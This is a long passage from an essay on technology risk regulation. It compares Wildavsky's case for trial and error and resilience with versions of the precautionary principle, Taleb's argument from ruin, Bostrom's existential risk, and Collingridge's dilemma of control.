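Clark's examples count against Wildavsky in one respect, because the forest managers were learning from experience. Spraying saved trees for years, and these early results gave no sign of the eventual problem. Trial and error misled the managers, much as it would mislead the farmers around Lustick's lake. Suppressing a danger also does not always lead to a worse one. Clark criticised vaccinating children against German measles because he thought it left adults open to serious attacks, and he preferred to let children catch the disease. By 2015 vaccination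 had ended its continuous spread in the Americas. The floods and budworms were different because managers could control the small disturbances but not the large ones.

Clark's title mentions witches because he compares modern risk assessment to the Inquisition. An inquisitor asked a woman whether she was a witch and tortured her if she denied it, since a witch would deny it, so no answer could clear her. Clark thought that scientists who ask "Is this a risk?" are in a similar position, because a chemical that passes one test can always be given a more sensitive one or tested at a higher dose. After the Spanish Inquisition burned accused witches at Logroño in 1610, the inquisitor Alonso Salazar y Frias investigated the accusations and found no real case of witchcraft. In 1614 the Inquisition's supreme council issued stricter rules of evidence, and the number of trials fell sharply. The comparison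 is unfair to toxicologists, because some chemicals do turn out to be poisonous. But it supports the reasonable request that regulators say beforehand what evidence would satisfy them, which Marchant and Stevens also make about precaution.

### Richer is safer

Wildavsky still had to show that safety rules cause deaths, and for this he relied on the link between income and health. In *Richer is Safer*, Wildavsky (1980) claimed that between 1870 and 1970 every increase in industrialisation and wealth, except possibly at the highest levels, came with greater safety from accidents and disease. In a version for financial analysts, also titled *Richer is Safer*, Wildavsky (1981) cited British figures in which people with lower incomes had higher death rates at every age.

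His explanation was that people with more money eat better, live in safer places, buy better-made goods and see doctors more often. A regulation that raises prices leaves people with less money, so some of them cut back on these things, and a few die who would otherwise have lived. Nobody can identify these victims, just as nobody can identify most of the people who die waiting for a drug. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World*, Wildavsky concluded that any regulation should, at a minimum, save more people than it kills. Walter Olson's favourable review in Reason, *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, repeats the legal writer Peter Huber's claim that, for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15 per cent rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace.

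Other researchers estimated how much regulatory spending leads to one death. In 1990 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney put it at roughly $7 million. Kip Viscusi's 1994 estimate, based on the share of extra income that people spend on health and safety, was about $50 million. In 1999 Viscusi, Randall Lutter and John Morrall put it at about $15 million. The estimates use dollars from different years, but that explains only part of the gap between them. The choice of estimate can determine whether a rule saves lives overall. If a rule costs $300 million and directly saves ten people, the spending would lead to twenty deaths at $15 million per death, for a net loss of ten lives, but only six deaths at $50 million, for a net gain of four.

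All such estimates assume that higher income improves health. Some of the correlation exists because people who fall ill earn less, and some of it probably comes from things like education that improve both. To that extent, taking $1,000 from a healthy person will not give them the death rate of someone who was always $1,000 poorer.

In the Cato Institute's *Searching for Safety*, a mostly admiring review of the book, Martin Katzman wrote that wealth had clearly made societies safer on average, but that a little more wealth might not make them safer still. Utah was poorer than Nevada, yet its people lived much longer. Wealth also buys alcohol and rich food, and people often earn it in sedentary, stressful jobs. He added that Wildavsky had not shown how a rise in absolute rather than relative wealth improves health in a rich country.

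Wildavsky and his critics also disagreed about where the wealth came from. He credited capitalism, which he regarded as large-scale trial and error. Byrne and Martinez (1989), in *Ghastly Science*, called this a myth in which adventurous entrepreneurs sacrifice their fortunes and everyone ends up safe and happy. Short cited the sociologist William Ogburn, who had found that technological development explained living standards better than private ownership did. Wildavsky could accept Ogburn's finding and reply that free markets are good at developing technology.

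The history of disease gives some support to both sides. According to the Econlib article, typhoid killed about 27 of every 100,000 Americans each year at the start of the twentieth century and almost none by 1950. Cleaner water was a large part of the reason, and a city that filters and chlorinates its water is preventing a danger in advance. Wildavsky approved of such public-health measures, and poor cities struggle to pay for them. Wealth therefore did save lives, but largely by funding anticipatory measures. Wildavsky's argument is most persuasive against rules that cost an enormous amount and save very few people. For more ordinary rules, the numbers are too uncertain to show whether it holds.

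### When safety devices add danger

A safety measure can also do harm directly, by interfering with another one. Wildavsky developed this point with Elizabeth Nichols, a doctoral student in sociology, in a chapter on nuclear power. *Nuclear Power Regulation*, their shorter version published in 1987, described how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission specified reactors part by part, sometimes down to the number of times a worker should turn a screw.

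Their best example is the protection of pipes against earthquakes. Engineers attach pipes to the reactor building with "snubbers", devices that damp vibration, but adding more of them can add risks. A reactor's pipes heat up or cool down by hundreds of degrees whenever operators start it or shut it down, which happens far more often than an earthquake, and pipes that cannot move freely suffer more stress each time. Snubbers can also fail. Workers have to remove them for inspection and may reinstall them misaligned, and in older, cramped plants the extra equipment keeps workers near radiation for longer. An inspector complained to Nichols and Wildavsky that "four snubbers have become 4,000 or 5,000 snubbers".

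Hydrogen poses a similar problem. It can build up in the containment building during an accident and then burn or explode. Filling the building with nitrogen prevents this, because hydrogen needs oxygen to burn. But staff then need breathing apparatus to work in a hot, crowded space, so they inspect the equipment less often and may miss a fault that causes an accident. The Tennessee Valley Authority chose instead to install igniters that would burn off the hydrogen in small amounts.

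These cases show that a regulator cannot judge a device without looking at the rest of the plant, but not that American reactors had become more dangerous overall. Nichols and Wildavsky wrote that nobody knew how safe the add-a-device approach had left the reactors. Engineers also identified several of these conflicts by analysis, before anybody was hurt. At one Florida plant, for example, the commission's staff decided against extra test runs of the emergency diesel generators because the tests might wear the generators out. Better anticipation would solve much of the problem. The commission could, for instance, set a standard for the plant's performance and leave the details to its owner, which would still be regulation in advance.

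Nichols and Wildavsky's most dramatic example is the 1986 Chernobyl accident, which they present as a disaster caused by testing for safety. Operators were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could supply emergency power during a blackout. To run the test, they disabled several automatic shutdown and cooling systems, and the reactor went out of control, killing at least 31 people. But the test was itself a trial, and nobody could correct its error, so the example also counts against relying on trial and error.

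### Who is hurt, and who pays for recovery

Wildavsky judged policies by their total benefits and harms. But the people who gain from a trial are often not the people it injures. For example, a factory's customers may get cheaper paint while the families downwind breathe its fumes. Short thought this approach left out fairness, and doubted that vague future benefits would comfort people who might suffer from somebody else's mistake. The rule of sacrifice makes this problem worse because the "parts" of a society are people who may refuse to be sacrificed, unlike the cells a body loses to stay healthy.

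Wildavsky's best answer was that restriction also harms people. Expensive energy, he wrote in his 1979 letter, hurts poor people most, because they need new resources to improve their lives. No policy spares everyone, so the question is who will bear which risk. That is true, but answering it requires comparing who gains and loses in each case, which adding up the totals does not do. Katzman's review for the Cato Institute suggested spreading the financial losses, so that a few unlucky people do not pay for a technology that benefits millions. He was surprised that Wildavsky attacked the courts, which spread some of these losses. Wildavsky complained that American judges had made companies and towns liable even when they had not been careless, so that liability had become a kind of regulation. Short replied that the older law had often been callous, and that even the newer law did little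 to deter companies from causing injuries that take years to appear.

Resilience also costs money before anything goes wrong, because hospitals need spare beds and laboratories need trained staff in advance. Wildavsky expected growth to provide most of this, since a rich society with many inventive firms has resources it can turn to unforeseen uses. The response to AIDS is a reasonable example. But general wealth does not guarantee a good response. Short describes Lee Clarke's study of a 1981 fire at a state office building in Binghamton, New York, which spread toxic soot through the building and into the streets. The building was fairly new and the best available science was at hand, yet city, county, state and federal agencies struggled for a long time over who was responsible and how much contamination was acceptable. Sealed ventilation shafts, a cheap precaution, would have kept the chemicals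 in one room and done more than a great deal of resilience. The fire code required them, but the state had exempted itself.

The other main weakness is that Wildavsky chose examples in which somebody survives to learn, such as bodies recovering from infections, forests growing back and industries learning from failed products. Short worried about damage to the biosphere that builds up over centuries and then passes a threshold. Katzman noted that a pessimist could say it was too early to judge nuclear weapons, engineered microbes and chlorofluorocarbons. He replied that nobody can disprove a fear about the future, while the end of plague and famine in advanced countries is a fact. That is a good reason not to give up technology in general, but it doesn't help much in judging a particular technology whose worst error would be permanent, because past recoveries provide no information about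 permanent errors.

### Permissionless innovation

Wildavsky died in 1993, and his best-known intellectual heir is probably the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who took *Searching for Safety* as the inspiration for his book *Permissionless Innovation*. The phrase means that people should be free by default to try new technologies and business models, and that governments should deal with problems as they arise. In a later book chapter, *Humanism, Ethics, and Responsible Innovation*, Thierer (2020) puts the burden on anyone who wants to slow a technology down to prove that the harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". He also expects them to propose a specific remedy and count its costs, which he says critics of technology often fail to do.

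If the "or" in Thierer's list means that any one of these properties is enough, a possible but unlikely catastrophe would justify a restriction, and Thierer would be closer to the supporters of precaution than he sounds. If the harm must also be highly probable, his test would exclude nearly every danger from a new technology, since there is seldom enough evidence early on to call anything highly probable. Either way, his list includes the severity and permanence of a harm, which Wildavsky's table left out.

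## The case for restricting dangers in advance

In most of Wildavsky's examples, somebody survives to learn from the mistake. People who want to restrict dangerous technologies in advance usually agree that trial and error works in such cases. But they point out that some errors leave nobody able to correct them, and that errors often injure people who did not choose to take the risk.

There is also a political argument for restricting dangers in advance. The philosopher Daniel Steel thinks governments tend to delay when a restriction would cost an influential industry money now, while the harm is uncertain, far away or in the future. He argues that if officials repeatedly act too late, they should adopt a rule that pushes them toward acting sooner. He describes the opposite of the pressure on the FDA, but both accounts can be right, because people can trace a drug injury much more easily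 than a slow harm like that from leaded petrol.

### Three versions of the precautionary principle

Advocates of restricting dangers in advance usually propose the precautionary principle. In *Precautions & nature*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein counted at least twenty definitions of the principle and found them incompatible. Most of the disagreement is over three claims of increasing strength. To compare them, suppose a company wants to put a new flame retardant in furniture, and a few studies suggest that it damages fish livers.

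The weakest claim is that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. In Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), governments agreed that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" to prevent environmental degradation. An official who follows this wording cannot reject a limit on the flame retardant merely because the fish studies are inconclusive, but may still reject it as too expensive.

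Sunstein considers the claim that missing proof is not a reason to wait trivial because everybody already accepts it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports Steel's reply that people have often cited missing proof as a reason to wait. Steel adds that the claim limits which methods officials may use. For instance, they cannot rely on a cost-benefit analysis that needs numerical probabilities when nobody has them.

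A stronger claim is that uncertainty justifies action. The 32 scientists, lawyers and activists who met at Wingspread in 1998 adopted it in a statement reproduced in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), from the Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting. They wrote that when an activity threatens health or the environment, precautionary measures should follow "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". They left out Rio's conditions that the damage be serious or irreversible and the measures cost-effective. Under this wording, the official has to do something about the flame retardant, though a warning label might be enough. The legal scholar Richard Stewart objects in *Environmental Regulatory Decision making under Uncertainty* that uncertainty as such does not justify precaution. He thinks regulators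 should instead consider how strongly people want to avoid large harms and how much officials could learn by waiting.

The strongest claim is that whoever proposes an activity must prove that it is safe. The Wingspread group adopted this too, and under it the company cannot sell the flame retardant until it has supplied the proof. How strict the rule is depends on how much proof it requires. SEHN wrote that those responsible must vouch for an activity's "harmlessness", which sounds like the demand that Wildavsky called trial without error. Many defenders have in mind a fixed standard of evidence that a good product can meet, as a good medicine can. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri argues that putting the burden on companies gives them an incentive to run tests, whereas letting them sell a product until somebody proves harm gives them an incentive not to look for any. She would divide the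 burden, so that people who want a restriction offer some evidence of serious harm and the company supplies information about its product.

### The argument from ruin

Nassim Taleb is a former options trader who writes about rare events. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) use an idea from gambling and insurance to define when strict precaution is appropriate. A gambler who loses everything cannot bet again, however good the later bets would have been. Taleb and his colleagues call such a loss "ruin" and want strict precaution only where a technology could ruin a whole society or the living world.

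Suppose each trial of a technology carries an independent 1 per cent chance of unrecoverable loss. The chance of surviving *n* trials is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90 per cent for 10 trials, 37 per cent for 100 and less than 1 per cent for 500. Taleb and colleagues use a risk of one in ten thousand. A society would very probably survive 100 such trials, but its chance of surviving 10,000 is again about 37 per cent. Each new trial still looks reasonable on its own. Taleb and colleagues conclude that policymakers should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

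Averages can hide this danger. Imagine 1,000 separate societies that each run 100 trials, with a 1 per cent chance of ruin in each trial, and suppose that every trial a society survives makes it 5 per cent richer. About 366 societies survive all 100 trials, each ending up about 131 times as rich as when it started. The average over all 1,000, counting the ruined ones as zero, is a 48-fold gain, so an adviser who looked only at the average would recommend the trials, even though the survivors' wealth does nothing for the 634 or so societies that were ruined. A car insurer can use the premiums of drivers who did not crash to pay those who did, but humanity as a whole has nobody to insure it, so it has to consider its chance of surviving the entire series.

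The arithmetic applies to a risk that stays the same from one trial to the next. If the first trial carries a 1 per cent risk and people learn enough to halve the risk after each trial, they have about a 98 per cent chance of surviving an endless series. Ruin is therefore not inevitable if people can learn quickly from events short of ruin, such as small tests or near misses.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that the harm from ruin is infinite because it lasts forever, so any chance of ruin carries an infinite expected harm that no finite benefit can offset. This argument is weaker because it gives a society no way to choose between two options that both carry some chance of ruin, even when one is a million times safer. Restriction can carry such a chance too. A ban on large rockets, for example, might leave people unable to deflect an asteroid. The survival arithmetic can still rank such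 options because it compares probabilities.

Like Wildavsky, Taleb and colleagues distrust planners' forecasts and credit progress to tinkering in which mistakes stay small and other people learn from them. They also share his worry that preventive measures can create new dangers, so they would rather remove the source of a danger than add a safeguard. But they disagree with his view that ignorance favours resilience, and argue for caution when ruin is possible. People who trust a model less should expect a wider range of outcomes, both better and worse than it predicts, and an unusually good outcome cannot undo an extinction. They therefore argue that people who doubt climate models should want stricter climate policies.

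### Why genetically modified crops and not nuclear power

Taleb and colleagues identify possible ruin by asking whether the harm would stay local or spread through a connected system, and whether one extreme event could outweigh all the others. One person can own more than the poorest two billion, for instance, whereas no adult weighs as much as ten average ones. When harm is distributed like wealth, a long quiet period is poor evidence of safety. Financial data, for example, looked stable from the 1980s until the crash of 2008.

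Taleb and his co-authors conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is good enough for nuclear power on a small scale, because its dangers are mostly local and scientists have studied them thoroughly. (Taleb disclosed that an association of nuclear operators had paid him for a lecture.) They want severe limits on genetically modified crops, partly because engineered genes can pass into wild plants, and nobody could then remove them. In 2014 almost 90 per cent of American maize and 94 per cent of soybeans were genetically modified, so an undetected effect on health would reach most of the population. They add that traditional breeding changes crops slowly and locally, so a harmful variety tends to die out before it spreads.

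Defenders of genetically engineered crops can accept the mathematics of ruin and still reject the conclusion, because a gene that can spread will not necessarily do damage. The potato and the tomato spread from the Americas across the world without an environmental disaster. Taleb and colleagues reply that farmers had improved those plants gradually over a long time, and that several lucky outcomes do not prove the next one safe. The point about luck is correct, but it applies to every new crop, so their case depends on whether engineered changes are more dangerous than bred ones, which is a question for biologists. Since the first half of the twentieth century, breeders have exposed seeds to radiation to produce random mutations, and farmers have grown some of the resulting varieties widely.

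Taleb and colleagues argue that they do not need a biologist's expertise to assess the risk of a new crop, just as someone who wants to know the odds at roulette asks a probabilist rather than a carpenter. But the probabilist already knows how many pockets the wheel has. People disagree about whether a new crop could cause ruin at all, and probability theory cannot settle that disagreement.

Some of their examples also fit the criteria badly. They use the nineteenth-century potato famine to illustrate the danger of planting one variety everywhere, but those potatoes came from ordinary breeding. A government worried about such a famine could require farmers to grow a mixture of varieties, engineered or not. They exempt antibiotics used on a limited scale, although they list drug-resistant bacteria among the harms of antibiotics, and such bacteria spread between countries.

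The choice of criteria has serious consequences for "golden rice", which scientists engineered to contain a precursor of vitamin A for people who lack the vitamin. Taleb and colleagues prefer alternatives such as adding the vitamin to other foods, and they compare using modified crops against hunger to playing Russian roulette to escape poverty. The comparison assumes that modified crops could cause a catastrophe, which their defenders deny.

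### Errors that nobody survives

In *Existential risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that nobody can manage existential risks by trial and error, because they leave no opportunity to learn from the error. He defined these as risks that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. People have learned to live with fire, machinery and cars largely by getting hurt and then changing what they did, which is not possible with an existential risk. Courts and insurers cannot help either, since both need someone left to compensate.

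Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence that the risk of extinction has been low. Nobody can look back on the extinction of their own species, so every generation will find that humanity has survived, whether the dangers were small or it was lucky.

Bostrom's argument rules out learning from the final catastrophe, but people can still learn from smaller events that resemble it. They can study a virus that escapes from a laboratory and infects three people to learn something about one that might infect everyone. How much this helps depends on whether small failures come first and whether they resemble the large one. Some writers claim that people will get only one attempt at advanced AI because it may meet neither condition.

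*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises Bostrom's definition of existential risk as too narrow because it excludes catastrophes that cause mass suffering across the planet without wiping out humanity. A war that killed a quarter of the world's population would probably not count. The survivors could learn from such a war, but a government should still try to prevent it, so the inability to learn from a disaster is only one reason for acting in advance.

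Bostrom also proposed a rule called "maxipok", which he discusses further in a later paper, *Existential Risk*. The rule is to choose whatever gives the best chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. It avoids the problem of infinite harm because people must weigh any existential danger a restriction creates in the same way as the danger from the technology.

### Risks imposed on other people

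An error that society survives can still be unfair to the people it hurts. A volunteer in a drug trial hears about the known dangers, agrees to take part and can leave, but nobody asked children whether they would accept lead in the air they breathed. Like Short, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects to adding up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. He also objects that cost-benefit analysis ignores whether anyone agreed to the risk.

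Climate change shows that the people who benefit from a risk can be far removed from the people it harms. The political philosopher Simon Caney points out that the benefits of high emissions go mostly to rich people, while the worst effects fall on poor countries. Future generations have no say, and the political theorist Catriona McKinnon argues that people should not impose conditions on their descendants that they themselves could not accept.

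The main statements of the precautionary principle address consent by giving people a say in decisions. In the Rio Declaration, governments promised to let citizens take part in environmental decisions (Principle 10) and to warn and consult neighbouring states that their activities might seriously affect (Principle 19). The Wingspread group wanted decisions to include everyone potentially affected, but neither its statement nor these Rio principles give any individual a veto.

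Giving people a veto over the risks imposed on them would stop almost everything, because every driver imposes a small risk on pedestrians who never agreed to it. Nor can anyone give informed consent to a hazard that nobody has thought of. Restriction also exposes people to risks without their consent, as when patients die waiting for an unapproved drug. The philosopher Stephen John answers that a government's duty not to harm its people is stronger than its duty to do them good, so a harmful approval is worse than a lost benefit. This argument works well when a government merely declines to fund something, but it is less convincing when the government stops a willing patient from buying a drug from a willing seller, because then the government is actively preventing the benefit.

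The argument from consent therefore supports a higher standard of safety when the people exposed cannot avoid the danger, gain little from it, or could never receive adequate compensation, but it does not support a general ban on risky trials.

### Does precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein's best-known objection to the precautionary principle is that its strong version gives no guidance. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, he argues that it "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". If a government rejects nuclear power stations for fear of accidents, electricity companies may burn more coal, which pollutes the air. A principle that forbids every possible risk to health also forbids both burning coal and going without electricity.

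Sunstein thinks people believe the precautionary principle guides them only because they look at some of the dangers and ignore the rest. In *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, Wiener and Rogers (2002) found that neither the United States nor Europe was more precautionary overall. Which one was stricter depended on the particular risk, a pattern that fits Sunstein's view.

An example from Hansson shows that even careful people can disagree about which option is cautious. A lake seems to be dying. Officials can add iron acetate, which would do some harm to land animals that drink the water, or they can do nothing. Scientists have three different opinions about what would happen. The table gives the value of each outcome, counting the death of the lake as −12 and the harm to animals as −5.

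| | The treatment saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under the "maximin" rule, officials choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so they would do nothing (−12 is better than −17). Under "minimax regret", they choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is the most they could lose by not having chosen the other option. That maximum is 5 points for adding the chemical and 7 for doing nothing, so they would add it. Hansson considers maximin the precautionary choice, while the economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits.

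The economist Alan Randall replies that Sunstein has attacked an unusual version of the precautionary principle, one that applies to any risk and assumes that action and inaction are about equally dangerous. Most wordings apply only to serious harm. Steel adds a consistency test, which a version of the principle fails if it recommends a precaution that it would also forbid. If banning nuclear power fails the test because coal is just as harmful, officials must change the remedy or the level of evidence they require, and then choose the cheapest precaution that passes. This answers the charge of paralysis, but it requires officials to examine the dangers of both the technology and the precaution, which is much of what Sunstein wanted.

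Martin Peterson made a more technical form of the objection, claiming to prove that every serious version of the precautionary principle conflicts with reasonable conditions for rational choice. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* disputes three of his premises, including his treatment of uncertainty. Rush Stewart, in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, has since extended Peterson's results to cases where people lack reliable probabilities or cannot compare the values at stake. These results count against certain exact decision rules, but they matter less to someone who uses the principle as a guideline and weighs it against other considerations.

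### A narrow rule for the worst cases

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to save the principle by limiting where it applies. He started from maximin, which is foolish as a general rule. Suppose that one option will yield either 7 or 6, and another either 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first because 6 is more than 5, and gives up the chance of 15 to avoid losing a single point. Gardiner, borrowing from the philosopher John Rawls, allows the rule only when four conditions hold:

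1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to unacceptable outcomes, while the guaranteed minimum is acceptable.
4. The threat is realistic.

Hairspray propelled by chlorofluorocarbons met these conditions fairly well in the mid-1970s. Nobody knew how likely severe ozone loss was, but chemists had described how it could happen, and it would have been very harmful. People could use a pump spray instead. A new drug for a fatal cancer fails the second condition because patients care a lot about the possible gain. A plan to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere may fail the third, since both carrying it out and abandoning it could end terribly. When a condition fails, Gardiner's rule gives no answer, so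 it avoids Sunstein's objection but leaves many hard cases to other methods.

Greg Bognar, another philosopher, argues that Gardiner's rule is unnecessary. He thinks people would reach the same decisions in the cases Gardiner covers if they treated the unknown outcomes as equally likely and chose the option with the best expected result. Defenders of the rule reply that not knowing the odds is different from knowing that they are equal. Hansson calls this confusion the "tuxedo fallacy", because people who make it treat an unfamiliar danger like a casino game.

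Sunstein himself accepts a narrow rule. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he proposed an "anti-catastrophe principle" for potentially catastrophic dangers whose probability regulators cannot estimate. Regulators would take special measures against these dangers, but would also count the costs, look for the least expensive measures and check whether those measures create catastrophic dangers of their own. This position is close to Gardiner's, except that Gardiner sets the possible gains aside once his conditions hold, while Sunstein always counts them.

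### What evidence is enough

Both rules require somebody to decide which dangers count as catastrophic. If the standard of evidence is too low, everything qualifies. Peterson once formulated a rule that removes any option with a non-zero probability of a sufficiently terrible outcome, but hardly anyone can show that such a probability is exactly zero. If regulators instead demand statistics on past catastrophes, they will exclude every danger that society could not survive even once, because such a danger has no past cases.

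The bioethicist David Resnik suggests asking whether a threat is plausible. Scientists should be able to give arguments for it, for example that it fits established knowledge or resembles a hazard they understand. He distinguishes plausibility from probability, since a threat can be plausible even if it will almost certainly never happen. A more contagious strain of H5N1 influenza is clearly plausible, because virologists know how influenza spreads and kills. The fear that a new alloy might poison the oceans would not count as plausible until somebody proposed a way for it to happen.

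Taleb and colleagues would look at how a system is connected, because scientists can often tell whether harm could spread without knowing exactly what the harm would be. This is a useful first check, but the dispute over genetically modified crops shows that regulators also need some reason to think that whatever spreads would do severe and lasting damage.

Randall makes the standard of evidence depend on the remedy as well as the threat. He would accept weaker evidence when a remedy is likely to produce more information, as a small supervised trial would. On this view, a plausible mechanism of harm may be enough to require monitoring or a test in an enclosed space, while a permanent ban needs considerably stronger evidence. This is better than a single threshold because a mistaken demand for monitoring does much less damage than a mistaken ban.

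The case for acting early is stronger when harm grows quickly. If the number of people affected doubles every week, a ten-week delay makes the problem about a thousand times larger. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, use this reasoning to argue that regulators should sometimes act on incomplete evidence about AI. They would let officials tighten safety standards after interim results from "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave, rather than wait for a full study. They argue that losses from delay often multiply, while losses from early action often only add up. That is plausible for an extra safeguard, but not for a restriction that slows economic growth, because lost growth compounds too. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, go further, claiming that international law already obliges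 states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, though they acknowledge that scientists disagree about how likely extinction is.

Regulators also need to decide what evidence would take a danger out of the catastrophic class. Otherwise a plausible mechanism could justify a restriction forever, just as no answer could clear the accused in the witch trials Clark uses as a comparison. For an engineered microbe, the evidence might be repeated experiments in sealed enclosures showing that it would die within days outside the laboratory and would not pass its new genes to other organisms.

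## A third position: limit the damage, then learn

A sealed laboratory for testing engineered microbes combines anticipatory regulation with trial and error. It imposes a restriction in advance, since nobody may release the microbes, but its purpose is to let people make mistakes and learn from them. Several writers have developed this idea into a third position. They agree with Lindblom and Wildavsky that people learn mostly from their errors, but accept that nobody can learn from some errors. They therefore want society to plan its trials so that errors are bearable, show up early and can be corrected. Edward Woodhouse, one of these writers, later called this "intelligent trial and error".

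### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to say what to change. Once they do know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). For example, by the time Arie Haagen-Smit traced the smog in Los Angeles to car exhaust in the 1950s, the city's residents had arranged their lives around driving.

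Collingridge put more weight on making mistakes easier to correct than on forecasting harms better. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he believed that people cannot avoid error, and he thought they should judge a decision partly by what happens if it turns out to be wrong. He preferred decisions with a low "control cost", meaning that a remedy is cheap to apply. He also preferred decisions that are "insensitive to error", meaning that people can find and fix a mistake quickly and that the mistake costs them little more than the right choice would have. Both qualities are more common when a system consists of many small units and people keep several technical options open.

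Suppose an electricity company expects to need another 1,000 megawatts in ten years. It can order one large power station for $1 billion, committing the whole sum at the start, or build a hundred small ones, ten a year, for $1.2 billion. If the forecast is right, the large station saves $200 million. But if the company learns after three years that customers will need only 300 megawatts, it can stop at thirty small stations, having spent $360 million instead of $1 billion. The small stations are cheaper on average if the chance of such an overestimate is above about 24 per cent.

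Collingridge thought energy planners tended to miss this advantage because they were caught in a "hedging circle". They feared shortages, so they assumed high growth in demand and built capacity to meet it. Customers then used the extra electricity, which seemed to confirm the forecast. His warning signs of an inflexible technology were long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He applied them to nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, irrigation schemes and the space shuttle.

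Small units can still produce large errors, however, if many of them share the same flaw. An aerosol can is small and cheap, but millions of them released the same ozone-destroying gases. A hundred small power stations could all contain the same faulty valve, so variety matters as well as size.

Genus and Stirling argue that people cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work. Their criticism is mainly of writers on "responsible research and innovation", a movement in science policy that asks researchers to consider the social effects of their work. These writers often use the dilemma to argue for consulting the public earlier, or reduce Collingridge's remedy to watching for errors. They tend to leave out his advice about scale, his debt to Lindblom and his distrust of experts. Collingridge thought that experts usually work for large organisations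 and are too optimistic about their employers' projects. In the 1930s, for instance, one scientist so dominated research on lead in the environment that his findings determined the limit for safe exposure, which was wrong.

Collingridge also wanted interest groups to share power over a technology, each with a veto. Genus and Stirling point out that he never explained how to identify the people a technology will affect. They also doubt that his small steps suit a problem such as climate change, which may require large changes quickly.

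### When the dilemma is mild and when it is severe

Taken literally, the dilemma is plainly false, because it implies that nobody can ever control a technology. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article written around 2016, Edward Parson examined when the dilemma had caused serious trouble over the previous few decades. He considered separately whether people understood the danger and whether they had the power to act on it. He found three kinds of risk for which the dilemma had been fairly mild and three for which it had been severe.

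| Kind of risk | Understanding of the danger | Power to control it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mild:** new technology that does harm in a familiar way | Good | Enough, though regulators often act late | Pollutants from burning fuel |
| **Mild:** complex system with many built-in safeguards | Limited | Strong, because competent organisations run it and few people oppose strict safety | Airlines, nuclear power |
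| **Mild:** research with an extreme worst case | Very poor | Strong, because public agencies fund much of it and the researchers know one another | Recombinant DNA, particle colliders |
| **Severe:** newly discovered way of doing harm | Poor and disputed | Weak, because the product is already in wide use | Ozone loss, build-up of DDT in wildlife |
| **Severe:** harm that depends on how people respond | Poor | Weak, because regulators have to control behaviour | Smartphones and road safety |
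| **Severe:** loosely defined technology | Poor | Weak, because rules easily miss their target | Synthetic biology, AI |

Parson concludes that a newly discovered way of doing harm is a better predictor of trouble than a new technology. A new engine, for example, mostly emits gases whose effects scientists already know.

He qualifies the successes he describes. Regulators of familiar pollutants usually catch up after the damage has begun, which is good enough only if nature recovers. In the research cases, experts knew so little that their risk assessments may have been a ritual, and society may have been lucky. The classification is also easier to apply in hindsight. Before anyone discovers a new kind of harm, the product that causes it may look like an ordinary chemical with ordinary risks.

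### Two conditions for ordinary trial and error

Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse had both worked for Lindblom at Yale, and Wildavsky encouraged and advised them when their project, *Averting Catastrophe*, was in difficulty. They began the book by asking why the United States had not suffered a catastrophe from a dangerous civilian technology despite many warnings. They expected to find that regulators had botched the job. Instead, they found what they called a surprisingly intelligent process, although they thought the record might also be partly due to luck or to harms that had not yet appeared.

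Morone and Woodhouse argue that ordinary trial and error works only if the effects of errors are bearable and people get intelligible feedback fairly soon after they act. These two conditions give a matrix with four cells. In the version below, nuclear waste is their example of very late feedback, and this report adds the other technologies as illustrations.

| | Errors are bearable | Errors may be catastrophic |
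|---|---|---|
| **Feedback is prompt and clear** | Use ordinary trial and error. Example: a phone app that sometimes crashes | Limit the possible damage, then use trial and error. Example: a large nuclear reactor |
| **Feedback is late or unclear** | Try several options at once, or run controlled pilot projects. Example: a roof coating that may peel after fifteen years | Neither condition holds, so protect first and practise on simulations. Example: burying nuclear waste |

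When one of the conditions fails, Morone and Woodhouse recommend changing the situation until trial and error becomes possible. Officials are tempted to rely on analysis instead, which Morone and Woodhouse think is a mistake, for much the same reasons as Lindblom.

How to do this depends on the problem. If feedback is slow, people can run several trials at once, as the Manhattan Project did with different ways of enriching uranium. This speeds up the search for something that works, but it does not make a slow harm appear sooner. If a chemical takes twenty years to cause cancer, testing four chemicals side by side still takes twenty years.

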